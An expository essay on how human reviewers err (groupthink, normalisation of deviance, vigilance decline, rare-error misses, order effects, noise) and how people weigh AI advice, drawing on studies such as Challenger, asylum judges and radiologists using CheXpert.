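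In 1972, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups under stress, especially those with a forceful leader and little outside advice, come to value agreement over a realistic assessment of their options. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take one another's silence for consent. Janis called this groupthink and blamed it for fiascos such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

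The evidence for Janis's full theory of groupthink is weak. He based it mainly on famous failures, and Roderick Kramer, who re-examined the Bay of Pigs with later records, gave more weight to Kennedy's political calculations. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams with directive leaders. How close the team members were made no difference. A chair who wants to hear objections therefore has more reason to speak last than to worry about how close the members are.

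### Warnings that become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

Engineers had known about trouble with the rings since 1981, when one came back eroded from the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion. But tests suggested that a ring would still seal with much more damage, and each joint had a second ring as a backup, so the engineers judged the risk acceptable. When later flights brought back worse damage, they analysed it and accepted that too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a 1996 book on the launch, called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that people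 had mostly followed the rules, with tests, reviews and paperwork at every step.

Safe flights reassured people far more than they should have. If the chance of disaster on each flight were 0.1%, ten safe flights in a row would happen 99% of the time. If it were 4%, they would still happen 66% of the time, so ten safe flights favour the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1.

The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at that temperature, and the engineers had found alarming signs of leaking gas afterward. NASA managers objected that a warm flight had leaked too. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves. One told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company withdrew its advice.

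The discussion concentrated on flights with ring damage and left out most of the others. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at all the flights and found ring damage on all four below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data.

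One disaster can't show how often normalisation leads to harm, since organisations tolerate many departures from their standards that never hurt anyone. But experiments support part of the mechanism. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people rate a fictional manager of a space mission. People rated the manager almost as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it went smoothly, and much more highly than when the same decisions ended in failure. An overseer who keeps dismissing the same minor alarm without harm may likewise be too reassured by the lack of harm.

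### When organisations correct mistakes

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce errors, but the timing matters. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read evidence from a murder case and gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The error disappeared if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they learned this only afterwards.

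Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think more critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they must answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they defend what they did. Thiokol's managers knew what NASA, their customer, wanted to hear, so having to explain themselves to it was unlikely to make them more careful.

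What people have to answer for also affects their decisions. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a failing product when they expected others to evaluate how they had decided rather than how the product did. But Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people sometimes let irrelevant details sway them more, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had.

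Averaging several people's estimates reduces error, provided that their mistakes differ. If n people's estimates each have a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have correlation r, the error of the average has standard deviation

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10, averaging five independent estimates reduces it to 4.5. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a hundred reduces it only to 7.1.

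People who see one another's answers may start to make the same mistakes. In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing others' estimates made people's answers more alike and increased their confidence without making the group more accurate. But discussion can help if the groups stay separate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires factual questions, then had some of them discuss the answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

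Disagreement within a group also helps. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave groups of three a problem like Stasser and Titus's. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when every member's first preference was wrong.

Appointing a devil's advocate to argue the other side is a weaker substitute for genuine dissent. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced a genuine dissenter came up with more original ideas than people who faced a devil's advocate. Facing a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A release board would therefore do better to include someone who really doubts that the system is ready, and to collect every member's written opinion before the discussion starts.

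## Repeated review and the detection of rare errors

Unlike a release board, which makes a few large decisions a year, radiologists, food inspectors and claims handlers make hundreds or thousands of small ones, mostly about cases in which little or nothing is wrong. Reviewing many cases in a row itself causes errors, which psychologists and economists have studied in people working without advice from a machine.

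### Watching for a signal

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a blank clock face with a hand that jumped one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In a two-hour watch, people missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance.

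*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sorts the explanations into two families. Depletion theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Underload theories hold that watching is so dull that attention drifts. Early underload theories, in which monotony made people less alert, could not explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later ones blame mind-wandering. A compromise theory holds that the supply of attention stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this and found that control declined along with vigilance.

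Both families of theory imply that breaks help, but they imply opposite changes to the work itself. The display should be simpler and slower if watching depletes people, whereas they need more to do if it bores them. The right choice may depend on the task. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a taxonomy by Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies that links the size and speed of the decline to the task's demands. Parasuraman found that people become worse at telling signals from noise mainly when events come fast and they have to compare each one with a remembered standard. In easier tasks, they mostly become more reluctant to report a signal.

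Someone watching a live system for brief warning signs should hand over to someone else after about half an hour. A lapse in attention matters less for a person reviewing files, because the file is still there when their attention returns.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers can miss things in plain view if those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in breast screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms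 with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal workload. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% when reading the same 100 images as a set in the laboratory.

Wolfe's explanation involves two thresholds: how suspicious an item has to look before the searcher reports it, and how long the searcher looks before giving up. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while people's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests some publication bias, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. Mind wandering may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily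 missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to it. The two explanations are compatible if people whose minds wander also give up searching sooner.

A higher threshold can be the right choice when errors are rarer. In the running example, where a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, the reviewer rightly sets a threshold that catches about 80% of the 20 errors. If only five of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the best threshold for the same reviewer would catch about 62%.

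Suppose the reviewer responds to the wrong losses and tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm equally. With 20 wrong outputs, the best threshold for that goal catches only 37% of them and rejects two or three good outputs. The number of mistakes falls from 53 to 15, which looks like a large improvement on any scorecard that counts mistakes, but the loss rises from 125 to about 240.

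Telling reviewers after each case whether they were right, without saying how serious a mistake was, encourages this shift in threshold. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback made the shift larger by about one standard deviation, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem in workplaces where people rarely get feedback. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some tasks. David Levari and colleagues (2018) had people judge whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals they would earlier have let through. Reviewers could likewise start objecting to trivial flaws as the system they oversee improves.

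The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. After short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people caught more rare targets in long stretches without feedback. They also raised more false alarms, as they should if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. An office could create such bursts by inserting cases with known errors, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

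Using two reviewers is expensive, and the result depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose each reviewer is as accurate as the one in the running example, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 20) | Good outputs rejected (of 980) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 49 | 125 |
| Reject if either rejects | 19.2 | 96 | 111 |
| Reject only if both reject | 12.8 | 2 | 139 |

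Many offices ask for a second opinion only before rejecting something. With these losses, this practice is worse than having no second reviewer. Rejecting when either reviewer objects helps a little, though less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### The case before this one

A reviewer's previous verdict can also influence the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tested for this effect in 150,357 decisions by American asylum judges. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival, so one applicant's merits should not predict the next applicant's. Yet judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum just after granting it. The difference reached 3.3 points when the judge was not extreme in either direction and had decided a similar type of case earlier that day. Among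 these decisions, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials.

Nobody can check whether an asylum decision was correct, so Chen and colleagues also used an experiment in which Indian loan officers judged real past applications. Officers who earned the same for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points, and it fell to 5 when pay depended on accuracy. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans out of six, so a bad loan was slightly more likely after a good one. But nobody told the officers this, and those with the most to gain from noticing it showed the smallest effect. Baseball umpires were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike immediately after calling one, even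 for pitches in the same place, and the effect was at least ten times larger for borderline pitches than for obvious ones.

The most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that streaks are rarer than chance makes them. A judge who has just seen two strong cases expects a weak one. The data cannot rule out another explanation, that an average case looks worse after a strong one. A self-imposed quota fits less well, because judges' and umpires' latest decision affected the next one even when the recent total was the same.

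If a reviewer approves a share a of cases, and an approval lowers the chance of approving the next case by b, then the share of decisions that come out differently because of the order is

2 × b × a × (1 − a)

With b at 3.3 points, that is 1.7% of decisions for someone who approves half of all cases, but 0.4% for the reviewer in the running example, who approves 93.5%. Order therefore matters most in evenly balanced judgements, such as which of two drafts is better.

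Food inspectors show the opposite bias from the judges. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, found that inspectors cited 1.5% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation at the unrelated one they had inspected just before. They suggest that a dirty kitchen changes an inspector's mood and makes violations seem more common. The difference from the judges may come from the task, since an inspector has to look for problems while a judge mostly weighs what the two sides present. A manager cannot assume the direction of reviewers' bias and has to measure it.

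Shuffling the cases at least stops the same kind of applicant from always following a strong one. The asylum judges' bias was three times larger when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, which is a reason to separate similar cases. The drawback is that people often work faster when similar tasks are grouped together.

### Less time for each case

Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, or 9% fewer by the fourth. They cited 5% fewer when a visit might make them finish late. The visits were not randomly assigned, but further checks suggested that inspectors were not saving cleaner places for the afternoon. The obvious response is to visit the riskiest places first and avoid starting long inspections near the end of a shift. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that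 inspectors would detect 11% more violations if they stayed equally strict all day and a bad previous visit influenced them twice as much.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from the US patent office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they rise a pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45 hours at the lowest grade in the comparison and 23 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). As examiners' hours fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an idea was obvious, which take especially long to write.

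Besides changing the hours allotted for review, the last two promotions reduce the supervision of examiners, but the earlier ones do not. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of years of experience because examiners are promoted at different speeds. Owners renewed the extra patents less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests lower quality but does not prove that granting them was a mistake or that a court would strike them down.

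Examiners under time pressure grant more applications because the law presumes that an application is valid and requires them to grant it unless they can write down a reason to refuse. If applicants had to prove their case, the same pressure would probably lead to more refusals. An office that cuts reviewing time should therefore look at what happens to a case when the reviewer runs out of time.

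### Do people tire of deciding?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. It has become a popular explanation for many failures in repetitive work, including people clicking through an AI agent's requests for approval. The most famous evidence is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break.

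Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who won less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last slots with quick refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings without anybody getting tired.

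Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites evidence that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate after issuing many in a day. But fatigue may not explain these results, since patients who come late may differ from those who come early, and analysts may leave the companies they care least about until last.

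Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem with data from a Swedish medical helpline. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for six and a half hours took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. The researchers chose their analysis before they saw the data. They assumed that fatigue makes information harder to process, and used rational inattention theory to predict that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, as a precaution, and would fall back on their own most common rating. The two groups' ratings were almost the same, and nurses did not show the predicted pattern just before a break either.

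Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio is less decisive than it sounds because it depends on the effect sizes assumed in the analysis, which treated shifts of several points on a five-point scale as plausible. The tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher. If the analysis had assumed effects of about 0.1 points, the same estimate would have favoured an effect of fatigue by roughly 3 to 1. The range of plausible effects is more informative, and it excludes anything much above a tenth of a standard deviation. This rules out a collapse like the one in the Israeli data, but a tiny effect is possible. Andersson and colleagues also could not determine whether tired nurses' ratings were less accurate, only whether they were different.

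Comparing ratings by time of day would have been misleading. Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 15% of calls at eight in the morning and 21% at midnight, probably because different people call at night. A manager might wrongly take that pattern as a reason to shorten shifts, though there may be other reasons to do so. The result does not apply to watching a screen for rare signals, where it is well established that performance declines within an hour.

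### Differences between reviewers

The outcome of an asylum case in New York depends far more on which judge hears it than on the judge's previous case. Chen and colleagues note that, over the same four years, two judges there granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three granted it in more than 80%. Because cases are assigned randomly, the judges' caseloads are unlikely to have differed that much.

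Most organisations have no such natural experiment, so they need a noise audit, in which several people independently judge the same cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters each quoted a premium for them. For every pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the two quotes by their average. Executives expected around 10% to 15%. The median was 55%, as with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. Nobody had noticed, because normally only one underwriter prices each case. The errors do not cancel out, since the company loses the customer when a quote is too high and loses money when it is too low.

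An audit can also show what kind of noise there is. Suppose three reviewers score the same three outputs out of 10.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Reviewer 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The scores for a single output have an average variance of 2.4. Only 0.7 of that comes from some reviewers being more generous than others, which Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. An office could remove it by adjusting each reviewer's scores up or down. The other 1.8 (the figures are rounded) is pattern noise, which arises because reviewers disagree about which outputs are better. Adjusting the scores doesn't reduce this, so the office would have to average several reviewers' scores or get them to agree on what they are looking for, perhaps with worked examples for each point on the scale.

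An audit doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it works even for questions of taste or policy. For the same reason, it cannot detect a bias that all the reviewers share. The test cases should be mixed in with ordinary work and look like it, because people who know someone is comparing them will probably take more care than usual.

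## How people weigh a machine's advice

When software gives a recommendation on a case, the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers call it automation bias when people give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and automation neglect when they give it less. Showing that people sometimes follow bad advice doesn't establish automation bias, because anyone who listens to an adviser at all will sometimes do that.

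### False prompts and missing ones

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias. As Skitka recounts in *Automation*, 80 students worked a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a needle entering the red zone. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, and for another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

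Students with the computer missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also obeyed 65% of the false prompts. The computer was still useful overall, since students with it responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, while the others averaged 84. Its users underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Professional pilots also obeyed false prompts. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the pilots said that a warning without other signs of fire was not enough reason to shut down an engine.

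Missing a problem that the machine did not flag is harder to judge, because the lack of a flag from a good detector is evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the running example gets a tool that flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of good ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. An unflagged output then has only a 0.2% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer should require stronger evidence before rejecting it. With the best thresholds, the reviewer would catch 48% of the errors that the tool missed, compared with 80% before. But the total loss would fall from 125 to about 48, because the reviewer would catch nearly all the flagged errors and reject fewer good outputs. Researchers who looked only at unflagged errors would wrongly conclude that the tool had made the reviewer worse.

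For Skitka's students, however, a needle in the red zone indicated an event whatever the computer did, so they probably missed events because they looked at the gauges less often. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that calling all such misses "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

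### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments have found people too reluctant to use a machine's advice. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In later experiments, people chose an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

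Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019. People in their experiments made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. A standard measure of influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 160 pounds, receives advice of 180 and settles on 169 has moved 45% of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight when Logg and her colleagues attributed the advice to an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when they attributed the same advice to other people. They called the difference algorithm appreciation. If an adviser is as accurate as the person receiving the advice and makes unrelated mistakes, the best weight is 0.5, and a more accurate adviser deserves more, so the difference doesn't show that people trusted the algorithm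 too much.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, and Logg's had not. People also tend to rate their own judgement above a stranger's, and Logg found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

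People's opinions of AI advice can also differ from how they use it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate regardless of the label.

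How well advice fits a person's beliefs may matter more than its source. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one of them, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. The researchers call this selective adherence, which closely resembles confirmation bias. It did not appear among 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, which took place soon after a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm that may have made officials more careful.

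Experience helps people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some drop was unavoidable for anyone who gave the suggestions any weight, which was reasonable after ten correct ones. The difference between the groups is more informative than the drop itself, because everyone received the same suggestions and the experienced radiologists had better evidence of their own to weigh against them.

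### An experiment with 227 radiologists

To tell whether people give advice too much or too little weight, a researcher needs to know what they would have concluded without it and how much it should have changed their minds. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to measure both, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. A radiologist saw each X-ray with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results.

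The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Its only input was the X-ray, and it gave a probability for each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

CheXpert, the AI, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an 85% chance of giving a patient with a condition a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. The radiologists evidently knew something that the AI did not, because using a statistical formula to combine its predictions with their unaided judgements would have raised this figure to 88%, better than 86% of the radiologists.

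Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments 18% closer to those predictions, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists took slightly longer with the AI than without it, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

The AI's predictions had no effect on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions clearly helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. When it gave a probability between about 20% and 60%, radiologists did worse with the prediction than without it. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but those who would have been confident that nothing was there did worse with it.

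The losses need explaining, because more information should never make a Bayesian's decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's model, with one weight for the radiologist's own view and another for the AI's evidence:

ln(odds with AI) = d × ln(own odds) + b × ln(AI's likelihood ratio)

A Bayesian who accounted for any overlap between their own evidence and the AI's would have d and b both equal to 1. The radiologists showed automation neglect, giving the AI's evidence an estimated weight (b) of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own (d).

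Underweighting can waste good advice, but it can't explain why advice did harm. Someone who moves toward the correct view but not far enough ends up between it and their old view. If that small move changes their decision, the full move would have changed it the same way, so the radiologists must also have been making another mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly reflects information the radiologist has already considered. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence counts that information twice.

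Suppose the odds that a patient has a condition start at 1 to 9. The radiologist's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the AI's has a ratio of 9. If the two are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3, or a 75% chance. But if the AI's evidence already includes everything the radiologist saw, the right odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. In that case, the AI's evidence should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 3.

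Halving the AI's weight in log odds replaces its 9 with √9 = 3. The answer becomes 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, which happens to be right. The table shows the answers this shortcut gives in other cases, alongside those from Agarwal and colleagues' weights.

| How the evidence overlaps | Correct answer | Treating it as independent | Halving the AI's weight | Radiologists' estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
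| AI's 9 is independent of the radiologist's 3 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| AI's 9 contains the radiologist's 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| AI's 3 is the same evidence as the radiologist's 3 | 25% | 50% | 37% | 34% |

With the estimated weights, the answer is too low in the first two rows and too high in the third. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would improve the first two answers and make the third worse. They need to know how much the AI adds to what they have already seen, and they can't work that out from a probability alone.

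Double counting can even push people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist who has read the X-ray and the history puts this patient's chance of having it at 50%, and the AI, using only the X-ray, estimates 30%. The AI's lower estimate would usually be a reason for the radiologist to come down a little. But if the radiologist treats it as fresh evidence, it counts in favour of the condition, because 30% is well above 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.9, which even at a weight of 0.26 raises the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 59%.

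Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as fresh evidence points in the opposite direction from discounting it properly for overlap with the radiologist's own information. In those cases, seeing the prediction increased radiologists' error, which would be expected from double counting but not from underweighting alone. Error fell in the quarter of assessments where both calculations pointed the same way and double counting did not exaggerate the AI's evidence. It rose in the rest, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

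This is good evidence of double counting, though the analysis that identified it was not preregistered. Results also varied around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of its output beforehand, so they might learn to combine it better with their own judgment through practice and feedback.

If people can't combine their own judgment with an AI's prediction well, an employer may do better to divide the cases between people and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the value of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, a cloudy patch in the lung, they concluded that the AI should decide alone when its confidence is high. When a missed diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without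 seeing the AI's prediction. An ideal Bayesian would never need the prediction hidden, because seeing it could only help.

An AI second reader, like a human one, adds little if it misses the same cases as the clinician. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that health systems check for this overlap. Before buying a system, a hospital can have the AI and the clinician read the same past cases separately, then count the errors they share.

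### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

The radiologists' results resemble those of many other studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

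The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

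The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination of people and AI. The higher of two similar scores in an experiment is probably partly luck, so it tends to overstate true ability. An employer also has to decide whether to rely on people or the AI before knowing which will do better. But neither point would explain a gap as large as 0.54.

The same group now has AI agents search for new experiments and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. Results on both measures were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed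 in other ways.

As AI systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. A person who makes the final decision will then tend to lower accuracy on ordinary cases, so the argument for having one will depend on the cases where the AI fails.

### When the advice goes wrong

Several recent experiments deliberately gave people faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, these physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct suggestions. If the errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, accuracy on those cases fell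 by about 23 percentage points.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their experiments, people answered reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and could ask a chatbot whose accuracy Shaw and Nave secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Surrender is a fair description because people could have checked these answers with a little arithmetic, though the accuracy results alone would also fit sensible trust in a usually reliable adviser.

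Checking is harder when a system gets worse gradually. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment on this that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

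These figures suggest that the physicians adjusted their trust in the AI too little as the quality of its advice changed. At the start, a physician who simply copied the AI would have been right 90% of the time, so 81% suggests too little trust. At the end, every correct answer required disagreeing with the AI, and the physicians did so more than half the time, even though the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

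A physician who gets no feedback can judge the AI only by how often the two of them disagree, and this is a weak signal. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the physician alone is right 75% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on 30% of cases if the AI is 90% accurate and on 45% if it is 60% accurate. Over 20 cases, that is about six disagreements compared with nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Even clear evidence may not be enough, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

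### Explanations and confidence scores

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice so that people can spot bad reasoning. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect.

The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But when an AI is better than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will produce such a gain, even if they become no better at noticing its mistakes. To show that explanations improve oversight, an experiment has to measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

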